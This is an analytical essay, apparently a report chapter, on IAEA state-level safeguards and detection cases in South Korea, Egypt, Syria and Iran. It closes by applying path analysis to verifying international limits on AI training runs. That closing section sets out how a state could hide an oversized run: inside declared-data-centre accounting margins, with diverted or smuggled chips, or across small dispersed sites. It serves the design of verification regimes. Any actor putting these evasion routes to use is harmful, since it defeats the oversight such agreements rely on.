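Under the Criteria, equal treatment meant the same checks at plants of the same kind. The Secretariat now promised consistent treatment of all states with the same type of agreement, meaning that staff would follow the same procedure for each state but could get different results.

In the 2013 report, the largest difference between states' annual plans depends on whether the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion. For a state without that conclusion, each annual plan has to cover every technical objective on every plausible path, but for a state with it, planners may select some paths and some objectives. Two states with CSAs and identical nuclear industries can therefore face quite different inspections because only one has brought an AP into force and satisfied the IAEA that it has no undeclared material.

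This has a sound technical reason, since the IAEA knows more about the second state. But a government that regards the AP as optional can fairly see the extra inspections as a penalty for declining it. The Secretariat's assurance doesn't remove that penalty, because the procedure itself treats the two states differently even though they have the same type of agreement.

Governments also worried about the state-specific factor covering a national authority's technical ability to keep nuclear accounts. Some thought it would count against developing countries. One state that was about to come under integrated safeguards feared that the IAEA might withdraw the state's broader conclusion because its national authority was too weak.

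Mayhew answers that none of the factors is a minimum standard. The IAEA can do less work in a country with a strong authority and has to do more where the authority is weak. The agency also offers help through advisory missions, which began in 2004, and COMPASS, a programme of training and equipment that began in 2020. Mayhew concedes that the IAEA might in theory lack the staff to make up for a weak authority in a particular year and so fail to renew the broader conclusion. The fear of an automatic penalty was therefore mistaken, but countries with weaker authorities will probably still be inspected more.

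### Subjective judgement

Critics argued that a state's "cooperation" is hard to measure and could become a euphemism for political trust. In response, the Secretariat listed what it would consider: whether reports are complete and on time, whether inspectors get access, how the state responds to questions, whether it accepts inspectors and issues their visas, and whether it grants them and their equipment the legal privileges in its agreement. Mayhew finds this convincing because there is a date or a document for most of these items.

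Under the factor for the IAEA's experience in a state, the list includes local conditions and the state's record of meeting its obligations. Libya shows that such a factor can be assessed from facts, without an opinion about the government. The IAEA could not renew Libya's broader conclusion for 2019 because the civil war kept inspectors from reaching every safeguarded location.

A more troubling item on the list is that the IAEA may also consider whether a state has been more transparent than its safeguards obligations require. In 2013 the General Conference had stressed the distinction between obligatory and voluntary measures. That distinction becomes less clear if voluntary openness can influence how the IAEA plans its inspections, because a state that only meets its obligations may be worse off than one that does more.

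A better list of facts also leaves open how much each fact should matter. Two analysts can agree that a state answered its letters three months late and still disagree about whether this calls for one extra inspection or none. They can also disagree about how long a path would take, and their judgement on that affects the plan much more than a late letter does. The supplement contained promises of uniform procedures and several layers of review, but no rule for turning these facts into a number of inspections. The critics had a stronger case on this objection than Mayhew allows, and the IAEA's later reforms tend to support them.

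### Intelligence from other governments

Russia pressed this objection hardest. It wanted to know how the IAEA would obtain information about a state's technical capabilities, and the supplement didn't satisfy it. In October 2014, two months after the Secretariat issued the supplement, Russia's governor on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, told a safeguards symposium that the IAEA seemed to expect governments to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He feared that the agency could become a supranational body for collecting and analysing intelligence.

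The Secretariat replied that the overwhelming majority of its information comes from the states themselves and from its own safeguards activities. In a 2019 speech, Amano added that the IAEA does not take information from other governments at face value or act on claims its staff find not credible. The IAEA's statute also invites members to share information that could help the agency. In the agency's defence, Mayhew recalls that in the early 2000s it quickly found that information the United States was using to justify the invasion of Iraq was "not authentic".

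That episode is good evidence that the IAEA can reject a false claim from its most powerful member. It has less bearing on how other governments choose what to pass on. Suppose a country with spy satellites sees a suspicious building in each of two states, but reports only the state it dislikes. Everything it tells the IAEA is true and staff check it properly, but only one of the two states has to answer questions, because vetting cannot make up for information the country withheld.

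The small share of such information in the total is not very reassuring either, because a single photograph can set off an investigation while hundreds of thousands of routine accounting entries may change nothing. The IAEA can reduce the imbalance by buying its own satellite images and searching open sources in every state. It can hardly refuse outside information altogether, since information from governments led inspectors to undeclared sites in Iraq.

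### The secrecy of state-level approaches

The IAEA does not show a state-level safeguards approach (SLA) even to the state concerned. It consults the state about work in the field, such as whether the agency can install remote monitoring, but the state doesn't see the finished analysis of its own possible routes to a nuclear weapon.

This is because an SLA shows which steps the IAEA watches closely and, by omission, which it doesn't. That information would be very useful to a government planning to cheat, or to a neighbour looking for a technical assessment of the country's weaknesses.

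Secrecy nevertheless makes the other assurances hard to check. The Secretariat says it treats similar states alike, but a government that doubts this can only compare its own inspections with what it happens to know about inspections elsewhere. It cannot see whether analysts assumed two years for secret reprocessing in its own case and five in its neighbour's. Under the Criteria, it could at least have looked up the rule. The Secretariat's answer to this objection was the weakest of its five answers in 2014.

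The IAEA could answer it better by publishing more of the rules while keeping the results for each state confidential. It has since done some of this. It first held informal consultations on the procedure with 25 members of the Board and other interested states. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its report to the General Conference, then explained how analysts now classify paths and set goals for them. Governments still cannot check how analysts have applied the procedure to a particular state.

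### From 53 states to 133

In 2014 the IAEA had SLAs for 53 states, all of them under integrated safeguards. It finished updating these in 2016 and wrote 11 new ones. In 2017 it added 62 more, the largest increase in any year up to 2020. Of these, 29 were for states that had an AP but not yet the broader conclusion, and 28 were for states with a CSA and no AP. The total reached 131 by the end of 2019. At the end of 2022, 133 states with CSAs had an SLA.

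Growth slowed because few states with much nuclear material were left to add. The 131 states already held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with CSAs, measured in significant quantities. The IAEA has therefore extended the method to nearly all the material it was meant for. For states without the broader conclusion, however, the IAEA intended to keep basing most inspections at declared sites on the Criteria.

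The IAEA reviewed its experience with the SLAs for states under integrated safeguards and reported to the Board in 2018. According to a 2019 paper by the head of the Department of Safeguards, Massimo Aparo, and his colleague Therese Renis, which Mayhew quotes, the lessons included the need to work out the procedures for acquisition path analysis (APA) in more detail. The agency also needed to make state evaluation groups work together more consistently, strengthen internal oversight to prevent discrimination, and develop software to record results. The Secretariat had promised uniform procedures in 2014 and was still trying to provide them in 2018. The emphasis on consistency suggests that the groups had not been reaching comparable results for comparable states.

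### The revised procedure

In 2019 the IAEA began a project to standardise path analysis. It planned to finish in two years but took until 2023. In 2024 it adopted the revised procedure for states with the broader conclusion.

Analysts now use a model secret plant to estimate how long a path would take, and the IAEA has set standard times for such a plant to process one significant quantity. They also have a common description of the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run one. If a path involves misusing a declared facility, they work out the time from that facility's technical features. They then sort the paths into near term (two years or less), medium term (between two and five years) and long term (five years or more).

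Each path has a "coverage goal", which is higher if the path is short or involves sensitive material or processes, such as separated plutonium or enrichment. Analysts give the steps performance targets that together meet the goal. The state evaluation group chooses inspections and other measures, and decides how often to use them, only after these targets are set.

In the earlier example, the state's 10-megawatt research reactor would need more than two years to produce enough plutonium, so any path that relies on it for the whole amount is medium term or longer. A 25-megawatt reactor would need less than a year. If the state could prepare the targets and reprocess them within another year or so, the path would be near term and would get a higher goal.

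This answers some of Kim, Renda and Cojazzi's criticism of estimates of completion time. Two groups using the same model plant will at least make the same assumption, which makes the analysis fairer, but the assumption may still be wrong. If a secret plant could work twice as fast as the model, the IAEA would underestimate the danger in every state at once, whereas separate groups making their own guesses might have got some states right.

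Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, the United States, Brazil and Germany, helped to develop the method. Russia, the best-known critic, therefore had a part in choosing the technical assumptions, though this doesn't prove that it has dropped its objections.

The procedure also brings back much of what governments had valued in the Criteria. Staff again work from common standards, fixed categories and numerical targets, and a reviewer can check whether they applied them. The standards now apply to paths instead of facilities, so they also cover a secret workshop or reprocessing plant. The IAEA describes the results so far as consistent, well documented and "reproducible". It does not explain how it knows that a given amount of open-source research or complementary access meets a target for detecting a secret plant. The Jülich group had the same problem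 with its detection probabilities.

By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had written or updated SLAs under the revised procedure for 45 states, more than half of the states with the broader conclusion. It intends to adapt the procedure next for states with an AP but no broader conclusion and for states with only a CSA. It will consider the five nuclear-weapon states and the states with item-specific agreements later.

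### What the figures show about cost

One reason for the SLC was limited money. In the five years before the 2014 supplement, the amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards grew by 14% and the number of facilities and other locations grew by 136, without a matching increase in resources. The IAEA hoped to handle the extra work by saving effort in states where it had already drawn the broader conclusion.

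In 2014 the states under integrated safeguards held 75% of all safeguarded material and accounted for about 50% of the safeguards budget. If the rest of the budget went on the other 25% of the material, safeguards cost about three times as much per unit of material in other states, so integrated safeguards appear to save a lot of money.

Path analysis accounts for only part of the difference in cost, and the comparison does not show how much. The states under integrated safeguards included Japan, Canada, Germany and South Korea, which have big nuclear industries. A large store of spent fuel under seal costs little to check relative to the plutonium it contains, whereas a small country with one laboratory still needs a visit, a file and a country officer. Remote monitoring had also reduced the need for visits, and by the end of 2013 the IAEA was using it for 278 camera and radiation systems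 at 123 facilities in 22 states. The state-level approaches of that time still based most of their inspections on a relaxed version of the Safeguards Criteria. A fairer test would compare the cost of safeguards in the same states before and after path analysis was introduced.

The revised procedure allows something closer to this comparison. In almost all of the states where the IAEA has applied it, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. Path analysis evidently does not need a larger inspectorate. The IAEA describes this outcome as consistent with its need to stay within existing resources, and staff consider the efficiency of the available measures when they set the targets. If a target had required twice as many inspections as the budget allowed, staff would have been under strong pressure to choose a lower one. The match between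 the new targets and the old budget is therefore only weak evidence that the old level of inspection was right.

### What the figures for 2025 leave out

In its Safeguards Statement for 2025, the IAEA reported nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. It applied safeguards in 190 states and drew a conclusion for 179 of them, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the statement. The other 11 still had the original small quantities protocol. The agency could vouch only for declared material in 32 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol, as well as in the 63 states with an additional protocol whose evaluation was still under way.

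Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) adds figures from a video the IAEA showed in Vienna in November 2026. In 2025 the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified over 24,000 seals.

These totals measure how much work the IAEA did, not how good it is at detection. If two of the 190 states had run secret enrichment plants in 2025 and the IAEA had missed both, the totals for cameras, samples and seals would be the same.

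The number of states with an SLA has the same limitation. An SLA commits the IAEA to look for each important step of a path, but a state counts as soon as its SLA exists, whether or not the planned search would find anything. Even a fall in the number of unresolved questions would be ambiguous, because it could mean that states were behaving better or that analysts were noticing less.

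## South Korea, Egypt, Syria and Iran as tests of whole-state evaluation

Past discoveries are better evidence of how well the IAEA detects secret nuclear work than the number of seals and cameras it uses. Undeclared work has come to light in South Korea, Egypt and Syria since the IAEA began to consider states as a whole in the early 1990s. For each country, it helps to ask what the government had failed to declare, how the IAEA learned of it, how long that took, and whether inspectors following a facility checklist would have noticed. Iran is a different kind of test because the IAEA has lost track of material there that it already knew about.

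### South Korea

South Korea has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) since 1975, and its additional protocol (AP) came into force in February 2004. That August its government told the IAEA that scientists had enriched uranium with lasers. By November the agency knew of four kinds of undeclared work, described in the Director General's report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

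| Undeclared work | When | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of natural uranium dioxide, barely enriched | Open sources, then a question to the government |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, less than 40 mg in solution | Swipe samples from 1997 |
| Production of natural uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections and South Korean statements in 2004 |
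| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium | South Korea's first AP declaration |

These amounts were all far below a significant quantity, the IAEA's estimate of how much material a bomb might need. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg significant quantity, and the uranium metal was about 1.5% of the 10 tonnes set for natural uranium. The laser-enriched uranium contained roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235, about a millionth of a significant quantity.

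In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in swipe samples from a research reactor in Seoul. The samples came from hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material, and the particles did not match anything South Korea had declared. Sampling hot cells was still fairly new, so the agency was cautious and did not raise the matter until December 1999. South Korea did not admit to anything. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the government acknowledged the experiment the following March. Swipe sampling had revealed less than a gram of plutonium 15 years after the experiment, but the IAEA then needed more than six years to get an explanation.

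Inspectors using an ordinary checklist might have caught this much earlier. The scientists had irradiated a declared fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for 82 days, then dissolved it in April and May 1982. South Korea's stock list for 31 May still placed the assembly in the reactor core, where an inspector would not have found it. In 1983 the country wrote it off as unirradiated, although it had earlier reported the irradiation, and anyone comparing the two entries could have noticed the contradiction. But the significant quantity for depleted uranium is 20 tonnes, so inspectors had little reason to investigate 2.5 kg.

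The IAEA was interested in the right building for the laser work but could not get in at first. In December 2002 and again in April 2003, it asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. Inspectors got inside in March 2004, once the AP was in force, but the government would not let them take swipe samples until it had submitted its first declaration. The government still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

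The declaration in August contradicted that. Scientists had fed 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal into the experiments and reached an average enrichment of about 10%, with a peak of 77%. The IAEA counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, involving about 14 scientists. The government said that only the president of the research institute had authorised them and that ministers learned of them in June 2004.

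If that account is true, the AP worked indirectly. The government had to describe its nuclear research, so officials had to find out what their scientists had been doing. The IAEA's earlier requests may also have made it seem risky to stay silent. Still, South Korea disclosed the enrichment before inspectors could prove it. Inspectors following the Safeguards Criteria would have had no reason to visit a laser laboratory that supposedly contained no uranium.

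The August declaration was also incomplete. Inspectors asked where the uranium in the laser experiments had come from, and traced it back through the metal to imported phosphate ore. They learned of some of the conversion work only through these checks. Their reasoning was close to acquisition path analysis (APA), since every step on a path needs material from the step before. But the checks came too late to establish the amounts, because South Korea had dismantled the three metal laboratories in 1994.

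The chemical enrichment experiment went undetected for 23 years, until open-source information led the IAEA to ask about it. The scientists had hoped to show that they could enrich uranium to 3% uranium-235, but they reached only 0.72%, barely above the natural level.

The IAEA found no sign that the undeclared experiments had continued, and called the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern". The Board agreed with that assessment, according to its chair's conclusion (IAEA 2004).

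### Egypt

Egypt's failures involved more material but less sensitive work. In February 2005 the Director General reported to the Board that Egypt had not declared about 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and 9.5 kg of thorium compounds. The uranium amounted to less than 1% of a significant quantity. Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium in the country's research reactors.

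IAEA analysts found their main lead in published scientific papers and other documents, in which current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority referred to work that the country had never reported. Swipe samples from hot cells had also shown traces of irradiated material, but Egypt had a harmless explanation, contaminated water from the reactor. The government supplied details of the unreported work once the agency asked.

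Egypt's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1982, so some of this had gone unreported for about 22 years. Under the Criteria, inspectors would have counted fuel at the research reactors, but none of the declared fuel was missing. The Criteria would not have required them to search published literature.

The scientists published their work, which suggests they did not think of it as secret. Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, which also noted that the country had no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Egypt's nuclear authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. Confusion is therefore a plausible explanation. If so, the case proves less about open sources, because scientists in a secret weapons programme would probably not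 publish their work.

The admission about the authority's powers is reported in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American think tank, which criticizes the Director General for leaving it out of his 2005 report. The paper's more serious criticism is that the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU) in Egypt in 2007 but did not mention them in the annual safeguards report it issued in May 2008. Such particles can come from an innocent source, such as contaminated equipment, but the omission left outsiders unable to judge whether these did.

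### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria called the site a conventional military base. In April 2008 the United States shared intelligence with the IAEA indicating that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Inspectors visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and found particles of processed natural uranium.

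Other governments therefore knew about the reactor before the IAEA did, and one of them had bombed it before the agency received their evidence. The IAEA's role was to test the claim, and in 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The case then made little progress for years. In 2024 the agency obtained swipe samples from three places allegedly connected with the reactor, and at one of them it found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. President Bashar al-Assad fell from power that December. His successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted inspectors unrestricted access after a meeting in June 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

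On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about another site and invited inspectors to examine it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, visited the site with a team in August. At a press conference in Damascus he praised Syria's "courageous decision to inform us that there was another place" (Naharnet, *IAEA chief says found 'tons of nuclear materials' in Syria*, 2026).

The site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste, according to Al-Monitor (2026). That is more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA has since put all of it under containment and surveillance, using measures such as seals and cameras. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on 19 August. They also visited a store with large quantities of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor.

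Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. In a confidential report of 1 September, the IAEA said it could now "establish that the former Syrian authorities had failed to report nuclear material, facilities" and activities. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026) lists the unreported facilities as the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and the fuel store. Grossi said a week later that the reactor had been almost complete, and Murphy (2026) of Reuters quotes him as saying that a reactor of this type could quickly produce material for weapons.

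The IAEA considers its questions about Syria resolved, although it was still waiting for some environmental sample results when it said so. In *Syria*, the British statement to the Board that month, Farrey (2026) said the questions had been outstanding for fifteen years. The fuel stayed hidden from the IAEA for almost nineteen years after the Israeli raid.

Israel and the United States may have known about the site before Syria's new government declared it. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes a store called "Site 99", which both countries had watched closely for two years and which Israeli officials linked to the reactor. Israeli forces bombed its entrances in late 2024, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*. The IAEA has not said whether Site 99 is the place Syria declared.

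A facility checklist would have been useless in Syria, because inspectors who counted the fuel at its only declared reactor, a very small research reactor near Damascus, would have found it all present. The excuse that the quantities were small applies to South Korea and Egypt, but not to Syria.

Path analysis would at least have produced the right objectives, since a secret reactor with its own fuel plant is one of the standard routes to plutonium. But analysts might have dropped that route from Syria's list. The country had little nuclear industry, and analysts who considered only Syria's own engineers might have decided that it could not build a reactor and separate plutonium within five years. With foreign help, Syria would have needed far less time than they estimated. That help would also have been hard to detect if it came from North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in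 2003 and would not have reported its exports.

Even a perfect list of objectives would not have given the IAEA access in Syria. Between 2011 and 2024, its staff had a good idea of what Syria had built and which places to ask about, but the government was unwilling to let them in.

### Iran after June 2025

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites there. Further attacks followed in a war that began in February 2026. Inspectors have since been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

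Before the first attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The double negative matters because the IAEA has not found that Iran diverted anything. The agency would have to write the same sentence whether the bombing had buried every container under rubble or Iran had moved the whole stock to a secret plant.

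IAEA analysts still have satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October that remote monitoring had shown no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild Iran's damaged nuclear sites. He added that "nothing replaces access to the facilities to verify the actual situation", as quoted in Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

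The images reveal some steps better than others. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant requires trucks, cranes and a power supply, so a lack of visible construction is fairly good evidence that nobody is restoring the plants at Natanz or Fordow. But containers of enriched uranium are small enough to move by road. Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons also takes much less work than enriching natural uranium to 60%, and a small centrifuge hall inside an ordinary building could do it. Images showing no activity around Natanz are therefore little evidence against either possibility.

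The IAEA can still use whole-state evaluation to identify which gaps matter most. The HEU is the material closest to weapons use, so inspectors should look for it first when they return. They also need to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the June 2025 attacks. Iran had agreed to a visit, but the attacks prevented it. Bushehr matters less in the short term because the plutonium there is still inside spent fuel.

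For the declared stock, though, the old checklist produces an equally clear result. Its timeliness goal for unirradiated HEU is one month, and by mid-November 2026 inspectors had been away for more than sixteen months. An auditor would have marked the goal as missed in the summer of 2025, without any path analysis.

The loss may also outlast the inspectors' absence. Grossi said on 18 November that the IAEA had been unable for about 18 months to keep track of enriched uranium at the sites attacked in June 2025, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Inspectors normally rely on an unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits. If they return and can account for only 398 of the 440 kg, the missing 42 kg would be less than a tenth of the total but would contain one significant quantity of uranium-235. They would have to determine whether the bombing had scattered it or somebody had taken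 it, and they might not be able to.

It is hard to predict when they will return. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as refusing access to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

There were four discoveries in South Korea, one in Egypt and two in Syria, if the reactor and the fuel are counted separately. The IAEA's own sampling, reading and inspections uncovered the Korean plutonium, much of the story of the Korean metal, the chemical enrichment and the Egyptian material. Governments disclosed the laser enrichment and the Syrian fuel, and foreign intelligence exposed the reactor. By this rough count, the IAEA found four of the seven, or 57%.

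The figure depends on the counting method. By country, the IAEA made the discovery first in Egypt but not in Syria, and South Korea could be counted either way, so the result is one in three or two in three. A stricter count might include only discoveries made while the work was still going on, which would exclude all the Korean experiments and the Syrian reactor.

Small quantities also make the IAEA's record harder to judge. By its own standard, the agency fails if it does not detect a reactor and 73 tonnes of uranium, but not if it overlooks 200 milligrams of enriched uranium for four years. If only cases of the larger size count, Syria is the only example among the three countries, and Iraq before 1991 would be another. In both, war or a change of government did much to open the hidden sites.

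These scores also all leave out undiscovered secret programmes, a flaw they share with the Jülich group's method of counting past cases. The known cases are a skewed sample as well. South Korea entered the record partly because it accepted an AP and then cooperated. Syria's fuel entered it because a new government had no interest in protecting its predecessor. If Assad had stayed in power, an analyst at the end of 2026 would have counted a probable reactor and no fuel. Governments that keep control of their secrets and refuse access are the most likely to be missing from the record, and they are also the ones the IAEA most needs to catch.

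A record of violations could understate the value of safeguards as well as overstate it. The IAEA does not publish everything it finds, as the Egyptian particles show, and it may settle many discrepancies before they become public. Nobody can count the governments that considered building a secret plant but decided the risk of discovery was too high.

Disclosures should be treated separately from detections, since inspectors can take more swipes or read more journals but can't plan for a revolution. South Korea's disclosure is closer to something they can influence, because the Additional Protocol gave the government a deadline and required it to question its scientists. Counting it as half a detection would be defensible, but counting Syria's letter as a detection would credit the agency with the Syrian government's decision.

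The cases support looking beyond declared facilities more firmly than they support formal acquisition path analysis (APA). They show that a swipe sample can reveal a gram of plutonium after 15 years, and that a published paper can reveal work that no inspector would have visited. Neither finding depends on a guess about how many programmes went undetected. The Director General's account of the Korean investigation does not mention APA, and the IAEA had reached most of its findings there before it began writing state-level approaches for most countries.

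Measuring a detection rate would require knowing how many secret programmes there were to find. The IAEA could approximate this with invented states. One team would write the states' files, including evidence of a secret reprocessing plant in some but not others, and an evaluation group would judge them without knowing which had plants. This would measure how often analysts miss a plant when they have the evidence, but not how often the IAEA obtains that evidence, which was the harder part in Syria.

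## Possible paths to an undeclared AI training run

If several states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, one of them, or a company based there, might secretly do so anyway. This is the AI case most like a secret route to plutonium, because the violator needs scarce physical equipment that inspectors can count. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running huge amounts of data through it. Proposals usually measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip.

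In an early comparison of nuclear and AI verification, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures, though that record leaves out any violations still undiscovered. He argued that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on AI chips need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed.

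Baker also pointed out that AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling, which exposed South Korea's plutonium experiment long afterwards. A finished training run leaves no particles, so if the operators delete their logs, inspectors have to rely on finding the model itself or on the staff's notes and memories.

### How large a run would break the rules

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which limit training compute. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues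 and by Anthony Aguirre would both ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP.

These limits imply very different amounts of equipment. The table assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, that a run achieves 40% of this, and that each chip needs about a kilowatt of power.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 0.03 MW |
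| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Their evidence is one test, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need a site almost 30 times that size, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could fit in a site the program would probably have missed. A lower compute limit therefore covers more models but also lets a violator use a smaller building.

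### What states would declare

In Baker's scheme, each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, as well as the machines that make such chips. States would keep data-centre chips only in declared factories, data centres, stores and recycling plants, or in transit between them. Scher and colleagues would go further and gather chips into monitored facilities, with monitoring starting at 16 H100s.

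In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposal to the use of thousands of chips for several months. They distinguish checking declared work from making sure there is no undeclared work, and describe six largely independent ways of doing both. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress on them.

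Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on chips already under monitoring than on finding hidden ones. The Safeguards Criteria had a similar bias before 1991.

### An invented state with 200,000 chips

This illustrative acquisition path analysis uses an invented state that has declared 200,000 H100s and accepted Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The state wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, which would take 2,900 chips 100 days. Here, 10²⁵ FLOP serves as the significant quantity.

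| Path | Source of the chips | Where they run | What inspectors might observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Declared stock, left in place | Declared data centre | Chip logs, data traffic or power use that doesn't fit the declared work |
| Diversion | Declared stock, removed | Secret site | Missing chips, construction, power use |
| Secret import | Smugglers | Secret site | Sales records, shell companies, construction, power use |
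| Dispersed run | Diverted or smuggled | 29 secret sites with 100 chips each | Missing chips, purchases, data traffic between sites |

The steps are the same as in the nuclear network: misuse, diversion, secret import and clandestine processing. The state might also manufacture chips in secret, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. One company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines such a factory needs. An analyst could reasonably leave out secret manufacture for now.

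The state could train the model at a declared data centre and report the work as inference, the use of finished models to answer requests. Satellite images would not help, because inspectors already know about the building. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of the declared work, then using power meters to check that all the declared jobs add up to the computing the site did. But the secret run would use only about 1.5% of the state's capacity over the 100 days. If the accounting had a 3% margin of error, the run would fall within it, much as diverted uranium can go unnoticed in "material unaccounted for".

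The state could also put half its chips on the run and finish in three days. Monthly inspections, the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium, would be too slow, so monitoring would have to be continuous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a data centre by cable. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it. This would make it hard to send the model out over the cables, but someone could still carry it out on a drive or use it inside the building.

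**Diversion.** Chip records would work best here. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the state's list and ask to see the chips. By the IAEA's sampling formula, checking 159 of the 200,000 chips would give them a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 2,900 missing, as long as they could recognise a fake.

A chip count has already revealed a gap of this kind. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia could not tell from the count where the other 50,000 were. Epoch says it is possible that none of them went to China, where American export controls ban their sale.

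**Secret import.** Smuggling on the necessary scale is clearly possible. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The invented state would need less than 0.5% of the central estimate. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to the American security think tank CNAS (2025).

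Investigators can still find some of this trade through indictments, sales records and online listings. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100s. Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. As with the IAEA's record, the actual detection rate can't be calculated because the total number of cases is unknown. The trade might also shrink if China joined an agreement, because selling these chips is currently legal there.

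Diverted and smuggled chips both need a secret site with power and cooling. At 10 MW, a data centre has large cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. At 1 MW, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. The invented state's 3 MW site falls between these sizes, and its power supply would attract much less attention than the huge one at Tarmiya did.

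Inspectors could look instead for purchases of cooling and electrical equipment, or wait for an insider to report the training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the American securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, which suggests that rewards bring people forward. Informing on a company would probably be easier than informing on a government whose own security service guards the site. Inspectors would then need access to the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has yet done so.

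**Dispersed run.** A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container and use about 100 kW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use as much. Koopmanschap and Barten see no external feature by which inspectors could recognise such a site. Dispersal has drawbacks for the state, which has to move data between 29 sites and involve more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), warns that advances in distributed training may make it difficult to exempt sites with only hundreds of chips from monitoring.

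### Steps a violator can skip

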